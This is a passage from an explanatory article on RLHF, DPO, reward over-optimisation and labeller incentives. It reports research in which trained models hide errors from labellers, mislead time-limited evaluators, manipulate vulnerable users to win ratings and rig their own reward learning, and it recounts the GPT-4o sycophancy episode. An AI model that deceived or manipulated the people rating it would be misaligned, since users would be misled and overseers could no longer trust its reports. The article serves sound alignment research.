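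Both studies used a gold model instead of people, so neither can measure errors in human judgement. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because labellers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

### When a better predictor trains a worse policy

A reward model that predicts labels accurately doesn't always train a policy that people find useful. Lambert and Calandra called this problem objective mismatch in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023).

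*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows how large the mismatch can be in creative writing. The paper studied reward models that read two stories and write down which is better instead of scoring each one. The researchers first trained a large evaluator on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the preferred one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used the evaluator to label more pairs and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Some of these models gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Finally, the researchers used each reward model to train a policy to write stories, and the large evaluator rated the results.

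The reasoning models predicted the evaluator's labels more accurately than the verdict-only models at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only model reached a higher peak rating. Higher accuracy also failed to produce a better policy within a single training run, where a reasoning model checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

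The ratings also rose and then fell, consistent with Gao and colleagues' curves. One policy, trained by a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, reached an Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a policy trained by the untuned version of the same model had a rating of 542, although that version was only about 60% accurate. A stronger KL penalty did not help in these runs. Reducing the penalty's coefficient, β, from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from under 400 to 1,122.

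The comparison between verdict-only and reasoning models is less certain than it looks, because the two kinds were trained differently and the evaluator was itself a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar models. Another, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the verdict-only policy's story in 42, which is too close to half to show which policy was better. Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. When the policy and reward model both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only policy at its peak began with the same line.

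### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the exact solution used in the example of 100 labellers:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score that would have produced a particular policy:

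$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry rule needs only the difference between two scores. Since A and B answer the same prompt, the *Z* terms cancel. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives, for a label that prefers A:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

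where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). Every quantity in this loss comes from the policy or its starting model. Training makes A more probable relative to B than it was at the start, without computing a score or generating new answers.

DPO therefore removes both the reinforcement-learning stage and the separate reward model, but labellers still do the same job and their votes are still pooled. If 70 of 100 labellers prefer A, the loss is lowest when the expression in brackets equals 0.85. If the policy starts out equally likely to write A or B and β is 0.1, it again ends up writing A 99.98% of the time. Hidden context causes the same problem, because the policy fits the same Bradley-Terry rule to the same pooled votes.

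Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that DPO and similar methods follow a curve of the same form as the one Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also lists DPO among the methods in which the problem persists.

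The basic, offline form of DPO also can't judge new answers during training, because it reuses a fixed set of labelled pairs even as the policy changes. Online DPO repeatedly samples two answers from the current policy and has a judge pick the better one. This keeps the labels up to date but brings back a separate judge, which was a trained reward model in the story-writing experiments.

Those experiments suggest that a separate judge can be worth having. In offline DPO the policy serves as its own reward model, so the two are always the same size. Raychev and colleagues used online DPO to train a policy with 4 billion parameters. Its peak rating was 1,488 with a verdict-only judge of the same size, 1,549 with a judge of 8 billion parameters, and 1,719 with one of 14 billion. The researchers did not run offline DPO or PPO for comparison, so the result supports using a larger judge within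 online DPO but doesn't show how the three methods compare.

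## When the trained model can influence the labellers

A policy training against a fixed reward model gains nothing by changing a labeller's mind. The labels have already been collected, so an output that would have charmed or confused a labeller earns only the score the reward model gives it. In key-press training, the agent could earn more reward by influencing the person pressing the keys.

The protection ends when the developers collect new labels, which they do to limit over-optimisation. In each new round, people judge outputs that earlier rounds have shaped, and their approval determines what the next round reinforces.

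Suppose labellers compare a hesitant correct answer with a confident wrong one, and 55% choose the wrong one because they can't check it. If the starting model writes each equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy after one round writes the wrong answer 88% of the time. If a second round starts from that policy and labellers judge as before, the odds of the wrong answer multiply again, to about 55 to one, a probability of 98%. If reading so many confident answers has also led 60% of labellers to choose the wrong one, the odds reach about 430 to one. This can happen without any planning for the second round, because outputs that happen to enlarge a small weakness in the labellers' judgement earn more approval.

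### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while optimising for it. It examines when such an agent can steer its learning towards a goal that is easier to achieve, and defines two properties that limit this steering.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's behaviour cannot change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Write *h* for a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, ξ for its initial beliefs about the world, and *e*(*h*) for the average of the reward functions it might learn from that history. The process is unriggable if

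$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy π, and remains so from any point partway through.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent merely discovers those facts. With μ for a possible world and *R* for a reward function, this means that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

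The agent's actions can change how much it finds out, but not the term *P*(*R* | μ), which links worlds to goals.

In their main example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which it should be. The child adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier goal and brings a reward of 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while medicine brings a reward of 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. The properties of this process depend on what the parents would say:

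| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing a parent | Property |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, on banker or doctor with equal probability | None, because either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each says banker or doctor with equal probability, independently | None on average, but it matters whenever they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | It decides the goal | Riggable |

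In the riggable case, a child who wants as much reward as possible asks its mother and gets 10 points instead of 1. It would still ask her if doing so reduced its reward by 1 point whatever its goal turned out to be, because 9 is also more than 1. Asking her would then be the worse action by either a banker's or a doctor's standards, but the child would do it anyway. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

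Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. An unriggable process need not be uninfluenceable, but it is possible to construct an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible worlds, with the same average reward functions and therefore the same best behaviour. The construction can produce strange goals. For the parents who answer independently, the true goal when both would answer "banker" is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

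An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this rule, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose to reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

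The researchers tested the career example on a small grid, where the agent had to walk to a parent to ask and then to a pile of money or a stethoscope. They took the mother's answer as correct. One agent learned its goal by asking either parent. The other had a counterfactual goal, defined as whatever it would have learned by following a fixed default route to the mother. With a charge of 0.1 for each step, the best policies earned these true rewards:

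| What the parents would say | Agent that learns by asking | Agent with the counterfactual goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each banker or doctor, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, banker or doctor | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent that learned by asking avoided them. Its beliefs already implied that answer, but its reward function gave half weight to each career until it heard the answer. It therefore went straight to the money, which earned a reward of 4.9 by its own reward function.

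RLHF with a fixed set of labels resembles another case in the same paper, in which an agent is told to maximise whatever reward was written in an envelope an hour ago. The agent cannot change what was written. RLHF with repeated labelling is more like telling the agent to maximise whatever reward somebody will write an hour from now. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because fresh labels correct a reward model's mistakes but also give the policy a chance to influence the labelling.

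### Labellers who see part of the work

If the labels are fixed in advance, the policy can't influence them, but they can still be wrong. A labeller can read two short summaries in full, but when a model browses the web, runs programs and edits files, the labeller may see only its final message or a log. In an early case from 2017, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

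*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns from such labels. In its model, the labeller sees some evidence, forms a belief about what happened, and compares two pieces of work by their apparent values, meaning their average values under that belief. The labeller's choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule, applied to apparent rather than true values. With unlimited comparisons, a standard reward model recovers the apparent values exactly, and the policy then maximises them.

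In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the labeller reads its log. The numbers here are illustrative. The installation works half the time, and a success is worth 10. A failure that the log reports is worth −5, and one that the assistant hides is worth −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Doing nothing is worth 0. A hidden failure and doing nothing both leave the log blank, and a labeller who sees a blank log considers them equally likely, so the labeller values it at −3.

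| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and reports errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −3 |

Reporting errors is best for the user, but hiding them looks best to the labeller, so RLHF teaches the assistant to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Labellers overestimate the learned policy's work by more than they would overestimate the truly best policy's, and the learned policy looks better as a result. The definition does not involve intentions. Here the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 2.5 to 3.5. The incentive would disappear if the labeller were more suspicious and believed that a blank log meant a hidden failure more than five times in six, because hiding errors would then look worse than reporting them.

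Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the policy corrects labellers' underestimate of its work by doing something that leaves the user worse off. Suppose that the log now stays blank after a successful installation, and that the assistant can add a long report which users dislike, reducing the value of a success from 10 to 8. A labeller who thinks a blank log means success only one time in ten values it at 1. The plain installation then appears to be worth −2 on average, although its true value is 2.5. Installing with the long report has both a true and an apparent value of 1.5, so it looks better than the plain installation and better than doing nothing, which appears to be worth 1. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to write reports that users dislike. If the labeller trusted blank logs nine times in ten, doing nothing would appear to be worth 9,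 and the assistant would learn to skip the job.

The paper's central theorem is that, in this setting, if RLHF selects a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the labeller sees. The theorem also applies to direct preference optimisation, because that method is fitted to the same labeller choices.

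Developers might do better by building the labeller's limited view into the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the installation problem, with a simulated labeller whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them. The corrected method found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the remaining version, the assistant kept hiding errors. Labellers who see the same log after two different events can't say how much worse one is than the other, so their labels don't determine the right reward function, even with a perfect model of their beliefs. Developers would also have to estimate a real labeller's beliefs, although the researchers prove that small errors in the estimate do little harm when the labels determine the reward function.

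### Evaluators before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF. The two tasks had known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Each model had about 7 billion parameters.

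For the reading task, they trained one policy on a reward model that imitated the verdicts people gave on such arguments without a time limit. They trained another on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, in imitation of their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own. The results of these tests had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

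The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python, and had them judge outputs for 250 questions on each task. The evaluators had three minutes for an argument and ten for a program, and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They earned more for correct verdicts, with readers receiving $3 for a right one and $1.50 for a wrong one.

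| Reward used in training | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted as correct | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Training hardly made the models more accurate, but people approved of their outputs more. In the first condition, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

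Wen and colleagues checked whether the evaluators had become careless. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in the first reading condition, 76% in the second and 90% in programming, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. However, the programming result comes from only ten people and barely reaches statistical significance.

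The policies learned to mislead people even though they had no contact with the evaluators and all the rewards stayed fixed during training. A reward model trained on human verdicts also learns which wrong answers people tend to accept, and a policy that exploits this can fool people it has had no contact with. In the first reading condition, the reward model was trained on verdicts from people who had taken as long as they wanted, so unhurried labelling was not enough to prevent the effect.

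When the researchers rewarded models for true correctness instead, the models were correct more often and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem thus came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

The size of the effect probably depends on the time limits. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which nobody can read carefully in three minutes. Like Lang and colleagues' labeller with a partial log, the readers were judging an argument about a text they had mostly not seen. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, and they tested only small models on two tasks. But they point out that developers' usual safeguard, looking over a few outputs, relies on people who can be misled in the same way. An automatic detector that had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately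 trained to write flawed code did little better than guessing on these models.

### Ratings from users

A model has more opportunity to influence its labellers when they are also its users. A contractor reads an output once, but a user may talk to a chatbot for weeks, ask it for advice, and rate its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If those ratings go into training, the model is trained on the judgments of people whose opinions it can change.

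Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat models on ratings from users simulated by language models. The chat models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when doing so earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly reveal the problem. Adding ordinary safety training, or having another model screen out bad conversations, reduced the problem in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The experiment shows what behaviour the ratings reward, but because the users were simulated, it can't measure how many real people are vulnerable.

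A milder version reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users and agree with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of the episode, reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the shift worse because they can favour agreeable replies.

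Tests before release mostly looked good, and users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But it does show that a user trial gives little protection against sycophancy, because the trial measured the same approval that the update had increased.

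### One policy that learns the goal and acts on it

Another school of research would give up the separation. In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the idea its standard form, in which the reward is *R*(*s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>; θ). Here *s* is the state of the world, *a*<sup>H</sup> and *a*<sup>R</sup> are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ is what the human wants. The robot starts with a range of possibilities for θ and narrows them down by watching the human act. A single policy determines both how the robot learns more about θ and what it does in the meantime.

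The human in this game also has a reason to teach the robot what she prefers. In the paper's example, a woman and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only the value of her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes only that θ is below a half, takes 0.25 as its best guess, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she likes them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

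One of each is her best choice when 1 + 50 is more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which is when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. She chooses her actions partly to teach the robot, so a robot that took them as a plain record of her tastes would misread her. Standard RLHF does not account for this behaviour. Its labellers answer the questions they are given, and the reward model is trained as if every answer were a noisy report of a preference.

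Supporters claim further advantages. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that an assistance game removes the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's reward depends on what the person really wants rather than on the feedback they give. The game also gives the assistant a reason to ask questions when the goal is unclear, and to do work that complements the user's own. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) made the general case for assistance games and showed that, once the person's way of behaving is fixed, the game becomes a decision problem with one agent and some hidden information, which existing algorithms can attempt.

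In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, θ is a fact about the world, settled before the game starts, so the assistant can discover it but can't change it. But the assistant has to infer θ from what the person does, using a model of how people with different wants behave, and if that model is wrong, so are the assistant's conclusions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw a mild form of this in a simulated navigation task. The robot did best when it assumed that its teacher was somewhat imperfect. It learned nothing from her when it assumed she acted randomly, and it couldn't tell many of her possible goals apart when it assumed she acted perfectly.

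*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which options they liked, each with an assistant. When the assistant had the correct model of the person, its help improved the results for most kinds of learner. An assistant that ignored the person's learning could leave them worse off than with no help.

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds, with perhaps ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues created a much larger game in the block-building world of Minecraft, where a player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. The assistant earns a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and loses one for each mistake.

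PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, failed at this task. Its assistant was wrong so often early in training that it learned to build almost nothing, and even after adjustments it built only about 7% of the house. The researchers think PPO struggled because it had to learn both to guess the plan and to act on its guesses from the same noisy reward. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains one network with separate outputs for predicting the plan, predicting the player's next action, choosing an action and estimating future reward. It then uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. Its assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated player's actions from 200 to 158. Learning the goal separately from behaviour thus helped here too, within a single assistant.

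To model the player, the researchers recorded five people over 18 sessions and compared eight kinds of simulated player. Models that played as well as possible predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than real players. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly. A model that combined imitation with planning was the best compromise, and the researchers used it to train the assistant they tested on people. Participants rated that assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

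The study didn't compare AssistanceZero with RLHF, which the researchers considered hard to apply to the game. It also didn't test the claim about deception. The training program knew the plan of every house and could score each block correctly, so the reward didn't depend on anyone's approval. For a chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that one language model could play the user while another, which knows the user's task, judges whether the assistant has completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low reward unless it also fooled the judge.

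In the newest theoretical work, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how quickly two such partners can learn to cooperate in a game repeated over *T* rounds. In each round the person privately learns what they want and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only the action. The researchers compare the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed plan for both partners, chosen with hindsight. Finding this plan exactly can take an impractical amount of computing, so they aim for a fraction 1 − 1/*e* of its reward, or about 63%. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

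Their algorithms fall short of that 63% by a total that grows roughly as *T*<sup>3/4</sup>, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the partners agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of the person's actions to plans for the assistant, the total grows only as √*T*, and halving the shortfall per round takes about four times as many rounds.

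These guarantees hold only if the person follows an algorithm too. The person's algorithm works out a good joint plan from everything they have wanted so far, rarely changes that plan, and leaves the assistant to adapt. Real users don't behave like this. The guarantees also allow a person's wants to change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins, so they don't cover a user whose wishes shift in response to the assistant's behaviour. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when wants can depend on earlier rounds.

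## Paying, scoring and selecting human labellers

Labellers' answers also depend on the terms of their work. The company that buys the labels, or the supplier that employs the labellers, decides how much to pay for each label, how long labellers may spend on it and who gets more tasks. These rules act as a reward function for the labellers, because they make some ways of labelling more profitable than others.

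### What each rule makes worthwhile

Suppose a labeller earns 50 cents per comparison. Reading both answers properly takes her four minutes, while choosing at a glance takes one. Careful work earns her $7.50 an hour and glancing earns $30. An hourly wage removes that difference, but it still pays the same for careless labels as for careful ones. Companies therefore add time limits and checks. One common check is the gold question, a task with a known answer that the company mixes into the ordinary work. Each rule has its own shortcut:

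| Rule | What earns the money | Cheapest way to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay per task | Finishing the task | Choose at a glance |
| Time limit | Finishing before the limit | Skim long answers, or guess |
| Gold questions | Right answers to the hidden checks | Take care only over questions that look like checks |
| Reviewer approval | Labels the reviewer would have given | Learn the reviewer's tastes |
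| Agreement with other labellers | Labels that match theirs | Give the answer most people would give |

Careless labellers can reverse the preference in the labels if they share a shortcut, whereas choosing at random only weakens it. Suppose careful labellers prefer A to B by 70 to 30, but half of all labels come from people who don't read the answers. If those people choose at random, the vote becomes 60 to 40. At β = 0.1, a policy that started out equally likely to write either answer still ends up writing A 98% of the time. If they all pick the longer answer instead, and that is B, the vote becomes 35 to 65 and the policy ends up writing B 99.8% of the time.

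### Effort the company can't see

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study labelling with a principal-agent model, an economic model in which one party pays another whose effort it cannot see. The labeller chooses η, the share of comparisons she treats carefully. On those comparisons her label follows the preferences of the wider population, and on the rest she tosses a coin. She and the company want different things:

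$$U_{\text{labeller}} = G(w) - E(\eta), \qquad U_{\text{company}} = \mu(\eta) - w$$

Here *w* is her pay, *G* is what the money is worth to her, *E* is the burden of her effort, and μ is the value of careful labels to the company. Each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last, so she is averse to risk. Each further step towards full care is at least as burdensome to her as the one before. She turns the job down if she could do better elsewhere.

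A company that could see η would pick the level at which the value of the labels most exceeds the wage needed to get them, and pay that wage. In practice it sees only the results of *n* checks. The labeller reads the contract and then chooses the η that suits her best.

Liu and colleagues compare two kinds of check. In the first, an expert labels the same comparison and the company records whether the two agree. In the second, the company shows the labeller the same comparison twice and records whether she repeats her choice. In both cases she passes a check with probability

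$$\frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where *c* measures how informative the check is. For expert checks, *c* is small when comparisons are close calls. If the labeller and the expert each have a 70% chance of preferring A, *c* is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16. A fully careful labeller then agrees with the expert 58% of the time and a coin-tosser 50% of the time, so the company needs many checks to tell them apart. For repeated questions, *c* is 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that a careful labeller effectively guesses the second time. With δ at 0.02, the value in the researchers' main simulations, a careful labeller repeats her choice 99% of the time.

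They estimated that on three of the four real datasets they examined, even an ideal expert test would need 100 to 500 checks per labeller. If each labeller produces 1,000 labels a week and the company assesses them weekly, experts would have to redo between a tenth and a half of the work. The company could hire the experts as labellers instead, but it would then need a way to check them.

The paper's main result concerns two simple contracts. A bonus contract pays a base wage plus a fixed bonus if the labeller passes enough of the *n* checks. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share she passes. Compared with a company that could see η, the company's loss shrinks at these rates:

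$$\text{bonus: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{I\, n \log n}} \qquad \text{linear: } \frac{1}{I\, n} \qquad \text{with } I = \frac{c^2}{1 - c^2 \eta_*^2}$$

*I* is the Fisher information, which measures how much one check reveals about η, and η* is the level of care the company would choose if it could see the labeller's care directly. Raising the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the loss to a quarter under a linear contract but only to about 44% under a bonus. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can beat the 1/*n* rate.

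The bonus does worse because it gives a labeller a strong reason to improve only when she is near the pass mark. If she is well above it, she can ease off with little risk, so she settles just above the mark, where bad luck sometimes costs her the bonus. Because she dislikes that risk, the company has to pay her more to accept the job. Proportional pay spreads the risk over all the checks. If the labeller were indifferent to risk, a linear contract would get the company everything it wanted, however few checks it made.

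The quality of the checks matters even more than the form of the contract. If the company wants labellers to take care on 80% of comparisons, each expert check (*c* = 0.16) provides about 0.026 units of information, while each repeated question (*c* = 0.98) provides about 2.5. The company would therefore need nearly a hundred times as many expert checks as repeated questions to reduce its loss by the same amount.

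This advantage depends on the assumption that careless labellers choose at random. A labeller who always picks the longer answer without reading anything would appear perfectly careful when questions were repeated, because she would make the same choice again. This kind of carelessness can reverse the result of a vote. An expert check would catch her whenever the shorter answer was clearly better. The contracts also have not been tested on people, since the researchers used real preference data only to estimate how clear-cut the comparisons were.

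### How to choose a gold question

Gold questions avoid the problem of close calls because the company chooses cases with clear answers. Suppose a labeller earns a bonus for getting at least nine of ten gold questions right, and she gets each one right 95% of the time when she is careful and 50% when she guesses. If she is careful on every question, she earns the bonus 91% of the time. If she is careful on half the questions, she earns it 19% of the time, and if she guesses throughout, 1% of the time. But if she can recognise the gold questions, she can be careful on those alone and guess the rest.

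A good gold question therefore needs a clear answer and must look like ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derive both requirements from a principal-agent model and propose a way to find such questions automatically. A reward model estimates the probability that people would prefer the first answer in each pair. The company selects the pairs with probabilities furthest from one half, because the model is most certain about those. Human experts can then remove bad candidates. The researchers recommend between a few tens and a hundred questions, because labellers can learn to spot a small set.

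They tested the method with a public reward model on six preference datasets. On most of these, for the 10% of pairs where the model was most confident, it agreed with the recorded label more than 90% of the time. They then recruited 90 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys.

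The researchers compared accuracy on the seven remaining questions between people who passed and people who failed:

| Gold questions | Passed both | Missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told people which answer to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good labellers from bad ones more sharply, but the differences are small. On seven questions, 11.1 points is about three-quarters of a question and 7.0 points is half a question. The comparison is also flawed because at least one added sentence told people to select the more harmful answer, contradicting the general instruction to choose the safer one. Some people may have failed because they followed the general instruction.

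Liu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary-looking questions also had a stronger influence on how people behaved. The experiment can't establish this, or that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn the bonus. It does show that gold questions can help a company find careful labellers. The seven ordinary questions also had fairly clear answers, so the results are weak evidence about questions where the answer is less clear.

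### Paying labellers to agree

When no answer is known in advance, a company can compare labellers with one another. Agreement pay is any payment or continued work that depends on matching someone else's label, and it can make honest labelling unprofitable.

Suppose the longer answer, A, is better than the shorter one, B, in 80% of comparisons, and labellers know this. Each labeller's private impression is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is better. A labeller earns a bonus if her label matches a colleague's, and she expects the colleague to report his impression honestly. Out of 1,000 comparisons, this is what happens when her own impression favours B:

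| | Comparisons | Her impression favours B | Colleague also says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 800 | 240 | 72 |
| B is better | 200 | 140 | 98 |
| Total | 1,000 | 380 | 170 |

Her colleague says B in only 170 of those 380 cases, a probability of 0.45, so she is more likely to earn the bonus by saying A. When her impression favours A, her colleague says A with probability 0.66. Her best strategy is therefore to say A every time without reading.

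A bonus for being right would have the same effect, because A is the better answer in 240 of the 380 cases where she leans towards B. For a single labeller, A is a sensible guess. But a company that pools many labels needs each labeller's own impression. If 100 people report honestly on a comparison where B is better, about 70 will say B and the company will get the right answer. If everyone always says A, the company gets the wrong answer in 200 comparisons out of 1,000.

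The company might even think that its labels had improved. Two honest labellers agree 58% of the time, and two who always say A agree 100% of the time. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement between labellers, warns that raw agreement can overstate reliability and is not an absolute measure of quality. One standard correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement with what chance alone would produce:

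$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

In the example, honest labellers choose A 62% of the time, so two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree 53% of the time. After correcting for this chance agreement, kappa is only 0.11. If everybody chooses A, observed and chance agreement are both 100% and kappa is zero divided by zero, a correct sign that the labels contain no information.

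### Peer prediction

Peer-prediction payments are meant to make honesty profitable again. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed using each person's report to predict a colleague's and paying the person according to how accurate the prediction is. In the example, the company would predict a 45% chance that the colleague says B if the labeller says B, and a 34% chance if she says A. Suppose it pays her the logarithm of the probability it had given the colleague's actual label, plus a constant. When her impression favours B, she expects −0.688 for saying B and −0.713 for saying A, before the constant is added, so honesty pays slightly better. The company has to know the 80% and the 70% to calculate these payments, and the labeller has to believe the same figures.

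*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) removed the need for those figures. In a simple version of their idea, a labeller gains one point if her label matches a colleague's on the same comparison, and loses one point if it matches his label on a different comparison. Someone who leans towards B has a 45% chance of a match if she says B, while her colleague says B on 38% of comparisons overall, so she gains 0.07 points on average. Saying A would lose her the same amount. If everybody always says A, they gain and lose one point each time, so they all score zero.

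Both schemes work only if a labeller's colleagues are also honest and labellers have no easier way to coordinate. Suppose one of the two answers in each comparison always contains a bulleted list, and that answer is the longer one half the time. If every labeller picks the answer with the list, their choices always match on the same comparison but match only half the time on different ones. Under the second scheme, each labeller then earns 0.5 points per comparison without reading the answers, about ten times the average of 0.05 for honest labelling. The reward for honest labelling may also be too small to justify the effort of forming an impression.

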